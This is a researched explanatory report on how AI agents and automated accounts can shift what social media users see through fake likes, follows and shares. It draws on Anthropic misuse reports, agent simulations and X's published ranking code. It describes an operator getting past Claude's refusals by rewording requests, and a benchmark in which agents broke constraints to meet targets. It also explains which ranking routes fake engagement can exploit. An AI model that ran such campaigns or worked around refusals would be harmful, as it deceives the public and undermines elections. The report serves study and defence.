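# How AI agents can change what people see through likes, follows and shares

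## How engagement can influence people without a message

Social media platforms use software to choose most of what their users see, and that software relies heavily on records of what other users liked and shared, whom they followed and how long they watched. Anyone who can produce many such records can change what strangers see, and what they think of it, without writing anything. AI agents can do this, and the posts they promote may be true, lawful and written by someone else.

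### Two posts and 200 likes

Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a bypass. Maria posts that the road would take twelve minutes off the drive to the hospital. Tom posts that it would cut through the town's last wetland. Both are real people and both statements are true. Then 200 automated accounts click "like" on Maria's post but not on Tom's, and write nothing themselves.

The likes can influence people in the town in two ways. First, they can affect the *ranker*, the software that chooses and orders the posts a person sees. If the ranker treats the likes as evidence that people want Maria's post, it will show the post in more feeds. Second, the likes can create *social proof*, the tendency to judge something better or more accepted because others appear to approve of it. A resident who sees 214 likes under the hospital argument and 14 under the wetland one may conclude that the town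 has made up its mind. Filippo Menczer, who studies social bots at Indiana University, described both effects in the technology magazine Stuff in February 2026. He described how bots used fake engagement to get X's recommendation algorithm to show their posts more widely, and how people tend to believe what everyone seems to be saying.

Either route can work without the other. If the platform hides like counts, the 200 likes can affect only the ranking. If it shows counts but lists posts strictly by time, they can influence people only through social proof. When both routes operate, they reinforce each other, because a post shown in more feeds gets more likes from real residents, and those likes raise the visible count and add to the engagement the ranker uses. These later likes are sincere, and deleting the 200 accounts would not remove them.

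Rules against fake popularity tend to target manipulation of either the numbers people see or the algorithms that rank posts. According to the law firm BCLP's *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Fake Indicators*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule covers metrics the public uses to assess somebody's influence, and the FTC decided against adding hidden metrics that bring an algorithmic advantage. Meta's *Inauthentic sharing* guideline addresses attempts to manipulate ranking. The company reduces the distribution of posts from people or pages that artificially boost views or engagement to gain distribution.

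### Signals, content and exposure

An *engagement signal* is a recorded action on a post or account that a platform can use in ranking, such as a like, follow, share, view, vote or report. These actions contain almost no language. *Thoughts & Prayers* (2023), a study of reaction buttons on the health-blogging site CaringBridge, groups them with cues that let people communicate without specific words. A moderator looking at a single like has no claim to check or insult to remove. Only the pattern of which accounts liked what, and when, might reveal manipulation.

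A comment can influence readers through what it says. It can also affect a post's ranking: the simplified ranking formula reproduced in Brown (2026), *Recommended Selves*, includes predicted comments alongside likes and shares. This report treats comments separately because these two effects are hard to measure apart. If the 200 accounts had replied to Maria, nobody could easily tell how much of the town's reaction came from extra exposure and how much from 200 arguments about hospitals. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction in a simulation. It models likes, reposts and quotes as the actions that directly affect visibility in the feed, and leaves out commenting, which it treats as conversation. A quote post fits both categories, since it is a share with words added. The FTC does list comments among its indicators of influence, which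 makes sense because its rule is about faked numbers and comments are counted too.

Signals can also push a post down. X's *Authenticity* (2025), the platform's policy on manipulation, bans mass false or duplicate reports as well as inflated likes, views and follows. Someone who wanted the bypass could have had the 200 accounts report Tom's post instead of boosting Maria's.

*Exposure* is how often the platform shows a post to people, whether or not they respond. *Amplification* means increasing a post's exposure, even if someone else wrote the post. Investigators usually want to know the *exposure lift*, which is how much more exposure a post got among uninvolved people than it would have without the added engagement.

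Say the platform's records show that it displayed Maria's post 1,800 times. The 200 automated accounts loaded it once each, which leaves 1,600 displays to uninvolved people. If the post would have had 1,000 without the added likes, then

exposure lift = 1,600 − 1,000 = 600 displays, or 60%.

The 1,000 is hard to estimate because nobody observed it. Tom's post is a poor substitute. If it had 700 displays, the gap between the posts would be 900, but that figure combines the effect of the likes with the other differences between a post about hospitals and a post about wetlands. It may also count part of the effect twice, because feeds have limited room and some of Maria's gain may have come at Tom's expense. The other step, leaving out the accounts that did the boosting, is easier. *CoSimRec* (2026), a simulation built to measure how far coordinated posts get into recommendations, divides users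 into ordinary users, opinion leaders and coordinated accounts, and measures what reaches the first two groups.

All of this works because likes serve as an *engagement proxy*, a measurable quantity that somebody pursues in place of the thing it is meant to indicate. Platforms pursue such proxies themselves. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes rankers that range from simple popularity counts to models that predict what each individual will do, and points out that clicks and views are an imperfect guide to what people want or value. A popularity count would rank Maria's post higher for everybody in the town. But according to Brown, most social media rankers estimate how users similar to the viewer engaged with similar posts, so likes from 200 accounts that resemble nobody in the town might have very little effect.

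### Three ways the same likes could arise

An *automated account* is one whose actions are chosen or carried out by software, which can be anything from a fixed script to an AI agent. An *AI agent* is a system that uses a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) to choose and take actions in pursuit of a goal, in this case on a platform. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the accounts, and the *client* is whoever pays for or commissions the work. They may be the same.

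The 200 likes could come from a campaign in which a construction company hires a marketing firm, and the firm directs its agents to like posts in favour of the bypass. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* of a more advanced form, in which agents with lasting identities coordinate with little human oversight and like posts so that a narrative appears widely supported. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) describes different levels of operator control, which include personas under substantial human direction and, at the most autonomous end, agents that revise their own intermediate objectives and redistribute tasks among themselves.

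An agent may also obtain fake likes that nobody asked for. Maria asks an agent to get her post to 200 likes by Friday, and the agent, left to choose how, gets them from automated accounts. She has the likes but not her neighbours' attention, which is what she wanted. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested for this general kind of behaviour in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They gave 12 models 40 tasks, each with a performance target that conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Each task had two versions, one telling the agent that it must reach the target and the other only mentioning the target and what depended on it. Under the softer wording, the share of runs with a deliberate violation still ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 56.4% for Grok 4.20. In 30 of the 473 pairs of runs, the agent broke the constraint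 only under that wording. The agents worked at a command line on tasks drawn mostly from healthcare, logistics and other businesses, with four on social media and moderation. Li and colleagues present the rates as a stress test, not as an estimate of what deployed agents do. The results therefore show that mentioning a target can be enough to lead an agent to break a constraint, but not how often an agent would fake likes to meet one.

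Some cases fall between a directed campaign and an agent with a target. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) placed ten agents among forty simulated ordinary users and told them to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The researchers set this purpose but gave no instructions on how to coordinate. The ten agents did not know who their teammates were, yet 82% of their re-shares were of one another's posts. This rose to 96% when the researchers told them who their teammates were. Even without that information, an agent searching for posts worth promoting would mostly have found its own side's, because only the ten knew the hashtag at the outset.

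The remaining possibility involves no campaign. Two hundred residents might each have a personal assistant that reads the feed for them and likes the post about the hospital because its user has elderly parents. Products are moving in this direction. *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* (Bell, 2026) reported that Meta's agent Muse can shop, send emails and plan trips for its user. According to *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* (Manic, 2026), Muse's web browsing appears as the user's own activity. A site that counts visits would then have trouble distinguishing the assistant from the person. Likes given this way can also change the user's own feed, and *The Like Trap* (2026) found that people who write posts can exploit this to steer what appears next. Schroeder and colleagues call personal AI a grey area, since a disclosed assistant might help people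 who lack the time or the language take part in civic life. X's *Developer Guidelines* are stricter about likes, requiring the user to initiate each one directly and forbidding automatic liking by keyword, account or schedule.

The three situations differ in what somebody asked for, but they may look much alike in the platform's logs, which do not record those requests.

### Automated, coordinated, deceptive, harmful

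People often treat these four words as interchangeable, and the phrase "bot campaign" seems to imply all of them, but each needs its own evidence.

Automation alone proves little, since X permits automated accounts that post earthquake alerts or sports scores if they carry a label and name whoever runs them. *Coordinated engagement* is engagement by several accounts that serve a shared purpose and do not act independently, and it doesn't require software. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) gives the example of activists who coordinate openly under their own names, and the opposite example of one person running one fake account, which is deceptive but not coordinated. A newer problem is that the 200 personal assistants might like the same post within the same hour without a common purpose, because they share an underlying model. A detector that looks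 only for similar behaviour could easily mistake this correlation for coordination.

An account can be honest about who is behind it while misleading people about how popular a post is. If all 200 accounts carried an "automated" label, anyone who opened their profiles would learn the truth, but the residents who saw only the number 214 would not. The FTC's rule, 16 CFR Part 465, classes any indicator that bots generate as fake, labelled or not. Earlier versions of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy barred networks of fake accounts from deceiving people about the popularity of content, but the current text refers instead to the identity or origin of an audience or entity.

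Harm is also separate from automation and deception. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) ran accounts with invented personas that liked posts and followed the people who posted them on a live platform, to study what its ranker showed them. The accounts were automated and deceptive to anyone who noticed them, but their purpose was research. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of Arab Spring protesters who hid their identities from the state and hate groups that coordinate under their own names. It also describes how teenagers organised on TikTok in June 2020 to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then stayed away. The rally's organisers, who had been counting on a full arena, might have called this deceptive, but Facebook's head of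 security said the company would not have treated it as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because it involved no fake accounts and no attempt to mislead Facebook's users.

*The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) scored Twitter communities in a UK election debate for coordination, automation and propaganda, and found that the three did not always rise together. They did in two communities, as one would expect of a "bot campaign". In another, labeled B60, the more coordinated users had higher automation scores but spread less propaganda, and Twitter suspended fewer of them. Automation scores are estimates from a bot detector, so the B60 result is only suggestive. Still, an investigator who took coordination as proof of harm would have singled out the wrong people in B60.

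### What an investigator has to establish

The answers build on one another, so the order matters.

1. Where does the signal enter ranking? A like might count in the main feed and count for nothing in the list of trending topics. If it enters nowhere, only social proof remains, and if the platform also hides the count, the 200 likes did nothing to the town.

2. How much did exposure change? The number of fake likes does not answer this. The platform may have discounted them, or a handful may have arrived at a moment when they counted for a lot. The investigator needs the exposure lift, and so needs a defensible estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

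3. Did the accounts act together? Similar timing and targets are evidence of it, but a real surge of support produces them too, and so might a popular assistant.

4. Who ran them? Maria gained from the likes and may know nothing about them. An opponent could even have bought them to discredit her. Finding the operator also leaves the client to be found, and if an agent chose the means itself, it leaves the question of what anybody actually asked for.

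5. What harm followed? A 60% lift for a holiday photo may hurt no one, while a much smaller one in the week of a close council vote could matter. The people to ask about include Tom, whose post may have lost its place in the feed, and the residents who stayed home from the meeting because they thought the town had already decided.

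## What AI agents already do with likes, follows and shares

The fullest accounts of what AI agents do with likes and shares come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Some operators ran their accounts through Claude, so Anthropic could see what they were asking for, sometimes before they had posted anything. A social media platform usually notices an operation only once its posts are circulating. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company can no longer see an operation directly once it goes live, and then relies on public posts, industry data and press reports. Its evidence is therefore much stronger on what operators tried to do than on what people saw as a result.

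### An agent that chose what to like

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes a business that sold political influence to clients in several countries outside the United States. The business ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with a persona that had its own political leanings. Claude decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts, according to what the client wanted. Anthropic considered these decisions the most novel part of the case. Claude also wrote the comments in suitable languages, wrote prompts for image generators and judged the resulting pictures.

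Anthropic did not name the clients. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists the United Arab Emirates, Iran, Kenya and some European countries among those whose interests the messages favoured, but that doesn't establish who paid. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but had not confirmed that any state was involved.

Anthropic wrote that the operation "engaged with" tens of thousands of real accounts. This probably means that the operation's accounts liked, shared or answered posts by that many people, not that all those people responded. Some may never have noticed. No post went viral, and the operator does not seem to have wanted one to. It aimed for steady, long-term engagement in favour of moderate political views, which moderators are unlikely to notice. Anthropic did not estimate exposure lift, so it is unclear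 whether Claude's choices put any post in front of more people.

### A setting for artificial views

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations. The one that focused most on engagement is GTG-84005 (GTG, or "Generative Threat Group", is Anthropic's label for actors it catches abusing AI). It was a commercial platform for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia and presented as a tool against disinformation. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it.

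The platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts. Its dashboard let the user set how many artificial views each target would receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister. The request was meant to support him, but that does not show that he or his office knew about it.

These numbers are not equally reliable. Anthropic reports the number of accounts and the request for a million views as its own findings, but it does not say that anyone fulfilled the request. The figures for what the platform achieved come from the operator, which used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build dashboards that counted the likes and views its accounts produced for each target. For one senior Malaysian official, these counts ran into the millions. Anthropic could not verify them, and a company that sells engagement has a reason to want high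 counts. Even accurate counts would not have measured influence, because they covered activity by the operator's own accounts, which exposure lift leaves out.

The fake views were one part of a larger product. The operator used census data and millions of voter records to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, with attention to divisions over race, religion and royalty. It ran a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, which republished rewritten articles under invented bylines. It also produced dossiers of made-up allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude refused some requests for this work and once identified a dossier as political defamation, but the operator softened the wording and kept building the product. The operator also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

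Claude judged individual posts in the 2025 operation, but in the Malaysian case it mainly built and maintained the system, and a person then picked a target and a number of views. Anthropic says the operator also used Claude to run the account network, so Claude may have made some of the choices. But a simple script could deliver a preset number of views, because that doesn't require understanding the post.

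### Agents that promote one another

Neither operation shows what agents do when the operator gives them a goal and lets them choose the method. In simulations by Orlando and colleagues, the campaigning agents mostly re-shared one another's posts. The researchers varied how much the agents knew about their team, and the version of the study in the 2026 Web Conference proceedings gives results for three settings.

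In the "common goal" setting, the campaign agents knew what they had to promote but not who their teammates were. In "teammate awareness", they also had a list of their teammates' names. In "collective decision-making", they also held a private discussion every five rounds. In each discussion, they reviewed how their posts had done, each agent proposed three ideas, and a separate coordinating agent sent the five most popular ideas to all of them.

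All the agents ran on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. Each simulation of 50 agents lasted 50 rounds, and the researchers ran each setting ten times. They gave the ordinary agents profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

| Average over ten runs | Common goal | Teammate awareness | Collective decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
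| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Share of campaign agents' follows that went to teammates | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Co-retweet similarity among campaign agents | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Co-retweet similarity among ordinary agents | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Re-shares per campaign post by ordinary agents | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments per campaign post by ordinary agents | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

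(Some earlier accounts of the study give 82% instead of 83% for the first figure.)

*Co-retweet similarity* measures how much the posts re-shared by two agents overlap, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If two agents each re-shared four posts and had one in common, their similarity would be 0.25 if every post counted equally. The researchers gave more weight to posts that few others had re-shared, because re-sharing the same obscure post is better evidence of coordination than re-sharing the same popular one. By this measure, the campaign agents overlapped two to three times as much as the ordinary ones.

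The agents' explanations suggest how this came about. One wanted to re-share a post because "it has already gained engagement from several teammates", and expected another re-share to widen its audience. In their discussions, the agents repeatedly recommended boosting whatever was already doing well, a tactic the researchers had not given them.

Orlando and colleagues conclude that just telling agents who their teammates are produces nearly as much coordination as letting them plan together. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the agents given the list of names were also told to "actively coordinate" with those teammates and warned that coordination was not optional. The jump from 0.83 to 0.96 might be due as much to that instruction as to the names. The common-goal result is less open to this objection, since those agents had neither the names nor the instruction.

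As the campaign became better organised, ordinary agents' re-shares per campaign post rose by 59% from the first setting to the third, while comments stayed flat. But the study does not isolate the effect of engagement, because the campaign agents also wrote posts, and these became more alike as coordination increased. A larger share of original posts also carried the hashtag. Some of the extra re-shares may have happened because the messages were better or more consistent.

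The simulation also lacked the kind of ranker that makes likes valuable on a real platform. Half of each agent's feed came from accounts it followed and half from other accounts at random, and the researchers describe no ranking by engagement. This could make the campaign look weaker than it would be on a platform that rewards engagement. Other features could make it look stronger, because there was no moderation and campaign agents made up a larger share of the population than they would in real life. The researchers present the results as a comparison between settings, not an estimate of real-world impact.

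The pattern held in a larger simulation with 100 campaign agents and 400 ordinary ones, where co-retweet similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.32 and then 0.40. But it depended on the model, and smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, often struggled to write campaign posts that fitted their context.

### How much of a campaign can run by itself

Automatic posting is already easy. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) tested it in autumn 2025 for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, and describe the experiment in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote posts to order, another service made the pictures and videos, and off-the-shelf software published everything through fake accounts. Once set up, the system posted without human help on every platform in the experiment, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok,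 YouTube and X. The researchers calculated that €10 would pay for hundreds of AI-generated videos or thousands of images.

The researchers bought the likes and follows from commercial sellers, who delivered more than 100,000 units of engagement from over 30,000 accounts without using GPT-4o. The system was hardly an AI agent, since the model only filled in the text and fixed software did the rest. The test is good evidence that fake accounts can get an endless supply of things to post at little cost, but the researchers didn't test whether a model can decide what to like.

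Anthropic has tested models on something closer to a whole campaign. It gives a model tools for obtaining accounts, posting and tracking results on several simulated social media platforms, and tells it to run a campaign lasting several weeks. The platforms ban accounts and limit how fast they can act, and the operator may change the objective midway. In one scenario the model must discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it must inflame divisions between demographic groups. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of each model, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests. It runs each scenario eight times at each of three sizes and reports the median score, out of 32, for the largest size.

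| Helpful-only model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it judged that the model would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign. It was less sure about Mythos 5.1 that September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that Mythos 5.1's scores fell within the range for a threshold called Tier 2. A Tier 2 model could run deceptive operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It could also build relationships with people, exploit their trust and change their beliefs without their noticing. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because Mythos 5.1 had nearly reached the top of the test's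 scale and because Claude had played the people the model was trying to influence.

This is a large change in a short time. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, which summarizes the test's first version, records Anthropic's view that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could not effectively manage a network of personas or coordinate their posts by itself. Anthropic has since changed the tasks and the grading, so the old and new scores are not comparable, but the later models have done better on what Anthropic describes as a more demanding test.

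The scores cover everything from obtaining accounts to writing messages, and Anthropic does not report separately how the models used likes or shares. The scores also come from models without their usual safeguards. The fully trained versions refused both tasks, which openly called for manipulation. The Malaysian operator met refusals too, but got much of what it wanted by rephrasing its requests.

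Moltbook is a forum modelled on Reddit that launched in January 2026. Its members are supposed to be AI agents, and their votes help decide which posts rise, so automated voting there cannot be treated as a warning sign. A run of votes for one post could come from agents that each judged it worth reading, from one owner who told many agents to vote for it, or from a person using a script in an agent's name. As with the 200 likes for Maria's post, nobody could distinguish these cases from the count alone.

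### What agents add to scripted bots

Commercial sellers already supply likes, follows and shares in bulk, so agents are not needed for that. Agents could add better judgement about which posts to support, when to support them and what to do if the platform takes countermeasures. The evidence is strongest for choosing posts.

A script can like every post that contains a certain word or comes from a certain account. In the town debating a bypass, a script that looks for "bypass" would like Maria's post about the hospital, but also a neighbour's sarcastic post saying "Great, a bypass, that'll fix everything". A language model can usually recognise the sarcasm and skip the post. It might also find a useful post that never mentions the bypass, such as a nurse's complaint about slow ambulances. In the 2025 operation, Claude made this type of choice for more than 100 accounts with different personas,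 so that each liked things its supposed owner might like.

A change in how fake accounts behave is further evidence of this. For the NATO centre's report, Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, compared data from 2018–2023 with data from 2024–2025. The older accounts mostly engaged with one another, in dense clusters that real users rarely entered. The newer ones more often commented under posts by journalists, influencers and others with an existing audience. Cyabra attributes the change to AI, which can find suitable conversations and write comments that fit them. This is plausible, but the evidence concerns comments rather than likes, follows or shares, and an account's behaviour does not reveal what software runs it.

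By that standard, the agents in Orlando and colleagues' simulation were old-fashioned, since they kept most of their re-shares within their own team. They may have had little reason to do otherwise, as nobody in the simulation suspended accounts for clustering. Agents facing real enforcement might spread their engagement more widely, though it is unclear whether Llama 3.3 70B could have done this well.

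There is less evidence on timing. Anthropic wrote that Claude decided "when" accounts would like or share a post in the 2025 case, but this seems to refer to the circumstances rather than the time of day. The simulated agents did respond to events by boosting posts that had started to do well, but a script with access to the engagement counts could follow the same rule. No documented operation shows an agent timing a like to help a post's ranking the most.

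The evidence that agents adapt comes from simulations. Mythos 5.1 scored highly in a test where platforms banned its accounts, and the agents in the collective setting revised their plans every five rounds. In the Malaysian operation, dashboards showed results, but the control for artificial views was meant for a person to adjust.

### How far the operations reached

Anthropic rates the reach of influence operations on the *Breakout Scale*, a six-category framework from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. In Category One, the content stays within a single community on a single platform. Higher categories mean that it has spread further, across platforms and into other media. These are some of the ratings in Anthropic's September 2026 report:

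| Operation | Where the content appeared | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian election platform | Several platforms, with no evidence that real communities took it up | Two |
| About 70 fake news sites linked to a French advertising agency | The network's own sites and X accounts | Two |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Channels on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Three |
| Iranian state-aligned propaganda | Several platforms, including channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards | Three |
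| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |

Most of the content that Anthropic found got little or no engagement from real people. The network of news sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and had more than 250 fake accounts to comment on and promote them, but real readers mostly ignored it. State media distributed the content that reached the most real people, through radio and television channels that already had audiences. This suggests that producing more posts and fake reactions is a poor way to find an audience.

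But the scale was made to track how an operation's own content spreads, so it works poorly when an operation boosts someone else's. The Malaysian prime minister's posts already reached real people, so they had nothing to "break out" of. Artificial views could have led X to show those posts to another 100,000 people while the operation's own articles and dossiers failed to spread, and the operation could still have been rated Category Two. The rating can't replace an estimate of how many more people saw the posts because of the operation, and nobody has published one for this case.

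The scale also doesn't measure how many people an operation reached. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos turned up on several channels across platforms, but it found no evidence that they had reached anyone beyond those accounts. Anthropic reports low authentic engagement for most of the content, though more people may have seen it than engaged with it.

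The sample is also unusual because Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new, which could exaggerate what a typical operator can do. Anthropic also shut several operations down before they could build an audience, which partly explains their low reach. Anthropic can only catch operators who use its models. Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind the simulated campaign, is free to download, and an operator who runs it on private computers leaves no record with any AI company.

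## Tracing how engagement enters a feed's ranking

The platform's ranker determines whether likes from an operator's accounts put a post in front of anyone else. X is the best place to follow this process because, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), it is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation code. The ranker for X's main feed estimates what each viewer will do, and other people's likes matter only if they change that estimate or help the post become a candidate for ranking.

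### How a feed comes together

Suppose Ruth, who lives in the town debating the bypass, opens her "For You" feed on X. The software assembles the feed while she waits. X describes the steps in the guide to its current code, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). Most of the figures here come from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the version of the code X released in August 2026.

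The software starts by gathering a few thousand candidates, which are posts that Ruth might want to see. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts and reposts from accounts she follows. Another, called Phoenix, searches the rest of X for posts that suit her, based on what she has liked, shared and spent time on. If no component retrieves a post, it can't appear in her feed, however many likes it has.

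Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts Ruth has already seen and posts by people she has blocked. Phoenix scores each remaining post separately, so Maria's post gets the same score whether or not Tom's is among the candidates.

Finally, X adjusts the scores and the order. It multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and the third by about 0.44, so that no single author fills the feed. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts Ruth doesn't follow by 0.75, and it thins out posts that are too similar to one another. The top 50 go through a last check for spam, violence and other problems, and Ruth gets 35 of them.

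X scores each post separately, but posts compete for places in the feed. Tom's post may be especially likely to lose a place to Maria's, because both are about the same road and X limits similar posts.

Other platforms work in roughly the same way. In Brown's general account, moderation comes first and about 500 candidates reach the scoring stage, but the later steps are much like X's.

### A score for one viewer

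The score is a weighted sum of predictions:

score = Σ w_a × P(a)

Here *a* is an action such as a like or a reply, P(a) is the probability that this viewer will take that action, and w_a is the weight the platform gives that action. The Σ means adding up the results for all actions. Actions that suggest the viewer would dislike the post, such as reporting it, have negative weights.

With invented weights and probabilities, the sums for Ruth might look like this:

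| Action | Weight | Probability for Maria's post | Adds | Probability for Tom's post | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Share | 20 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| Report | −200 | 0.0001 | −0.02 | 0.0005 | −0.10 |
| **Score** | | | **0.28** | | **0.34** |

Tom's post ranks higher because Ruth is more likely to argue with him, even though she is more likely to like Maria's post. The calculation doesn't include the 214 likes under Maria's post, so they can raise its score only by changing one of the probabilities. If they raised Ruth's predicted chance of liking the post from 10% to 12%, its score would rise from 0.28 to 0.30, still below Tom's. The prediction would have to pass 16% for Maria's post to overtake his. If Ruth follows Tom but not Maria, the discount for strangers would cut Maria's original score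 from 0.28 to 0.21.

In the August 2026 version of X's code, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20 and a report −234. JOPR points out that these weights multiply predicted probabilities, not likes and reports that have already happened. It is therefore wrong to conclude, as many accounts of the code do, that one report cancels out 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). A 1-in-10,000 chance that Ruth will report a post takes 0.0234 off its score, which is about what a 4.7% chance of a like adds. Reports need a large weight because they are so rare that they would otherwise hardly affect the score.

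### What X has published and what it has kept back

Twitter, as X was then called, first released its code in March 2023. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called it "highly redacted" and incomplete, but saw no sign that it was fake. The published weights gave a reply 27 times the value of a like. The code also favoured people who paid for a blue checkmark, multiplying their posts' scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. These details date quickly because platforms often adjust their weights, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. Twitter had already changed its published file once when that analysis appeared.

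In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the September 2025 version of X's code, which was about 615,000 lines long. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it. In 13 places they could trace no further because X had left something out, such as the model that scored every post. The code contained 30 weights, all set to zero by default, and X kept the real values elsewhere. The boosts for paying users no longer ran, although the ranking model still received each author's verification status.

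In their audit, Bekavac and Mayer also found that X had left parts of the 2023 system in the repository, although the new system didn't use them. Someone searching the files for a rule about likes could easily find one that X had abandoned. Bekavac and Mayer avoided this by checking that each piece of code was connected to the feed in the released version, though this doesn't prove that X was running it.

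In January 2026, X published a rewritten system in a new repository under xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Musk promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), but the next major one came on 15 May.

The new ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from xAI's language model Grok-1. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, explains that the ranker receives only records of engagement and numerical stand-ins for posts and people, so it doesn't read Maria's post, as a chatbot could, to predict whether Ruth would like it. Separate software examines what posts say, for example to find spam.

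The January release had no trained model, so outsiders could read the code but not use it to rank anything. In May, X added a small trained model and about 537,000 sports-related posts to test it on. X's two guides give different sizes for the small model, so it is safer to check the files themselves. X did not release the full-size model, its training data or the weights used in production.

X published the weights on 13 August, so they are no longer secret. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which carries a TechCrunch report, adds that outsiders can now run the ranker themselves. The report doesn't mention the training data. It is also unclear whether X runs the code it publishes. In July, Musk said that outside reviewers would be able to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

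### How other people's likes could get in

If Ruth's score for Maria's post does not include the 200 likes, the likes can only affect Ruth's feed by another route. The published code contains several possible routes, some only in older versions.

**Follow links** are the clearest route in the current code, but they work for reposts, not likes. Thunder stores reposts and offers them to the followers of whoever made them. If one of the 200 accounts has real followers in the town and reposts Maria's post, the post becomes a candidate for those followers' feeds. If the accounts have no followers except one another, their reposts only bring the post to each other's feeds. Accounts with real followers therefore give an operator an advantage that a larger number of isolated accounts wouldn't.

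Likes used to help posts reach new viewers in a similar way. The older repository includes a service that, according to X, finds new candidate posts by searching a graph of which users interacted with which posts. In the 2023 code, one filter normally removed a stranger's post unless someone in the viewer's network had liked it or followed its author, or the author had a paid checkmark. One like from somebody Ruth followed could therefore have done more to get Maria's post into Ruth's feed than 200 likes from accounts Ruth had never come across. By 2025, this filter was among the leftover code that no longer ran.

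Follows could also affect an author's reputation score. The 2025 code scored accounts with PageRank, a method Google developed for web pages that gives more weight to links from well-connected pages. Here follows take the place of links, so 200 followers whom nobody else follows add little to an account's score. Bekavac and Mayer found that this score reached the feed only as one of the ranking model's inputs, and they could not determine how much the model relied on it.

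**Learned similarity.** In X's older system, a method called SimClusters sorted about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities. The system matched a post to communities based on who had engaged with it, then looked for viewers with similar interests. Likes from accounts that behave like people in the town could therefore help Maria's argument about a hospital reach Ruth, while likes from accounts that mostly like cryptocurrency posts could send it to cryptocurrency enthusiasts.

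Phoenix also matches people with posts, but it uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that the model learns. It selects posts whose embeddings fit the viewer's. In this system, other people's likes can change where a post appears only through what the model learns from those likes.

X trains the production model continuously on real-time engagement, according to *Phoenix*, its guide to that component. The 200 likes can become training examples, which can raise the model's estimate of how likely others are to like the same post. This is the closest the 2026 ranker comes to counting likes, but the effect is much harder to predict than the effect of a simple count.

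One difficulty is that the model also learns from who gave each like. Two hundred accounts with strange histories may mostly teach it what accounts with strange histories enjoy. Another is that the model may not remember individual posts very well. The small model released in May has a table of a million entries for posts, and its sample of sports posts from just six hours contains more than half that number. Many posts must share entries, which blurs what the model knows about any one of them. (Each post uses two entries, which helps to tell them apart.)

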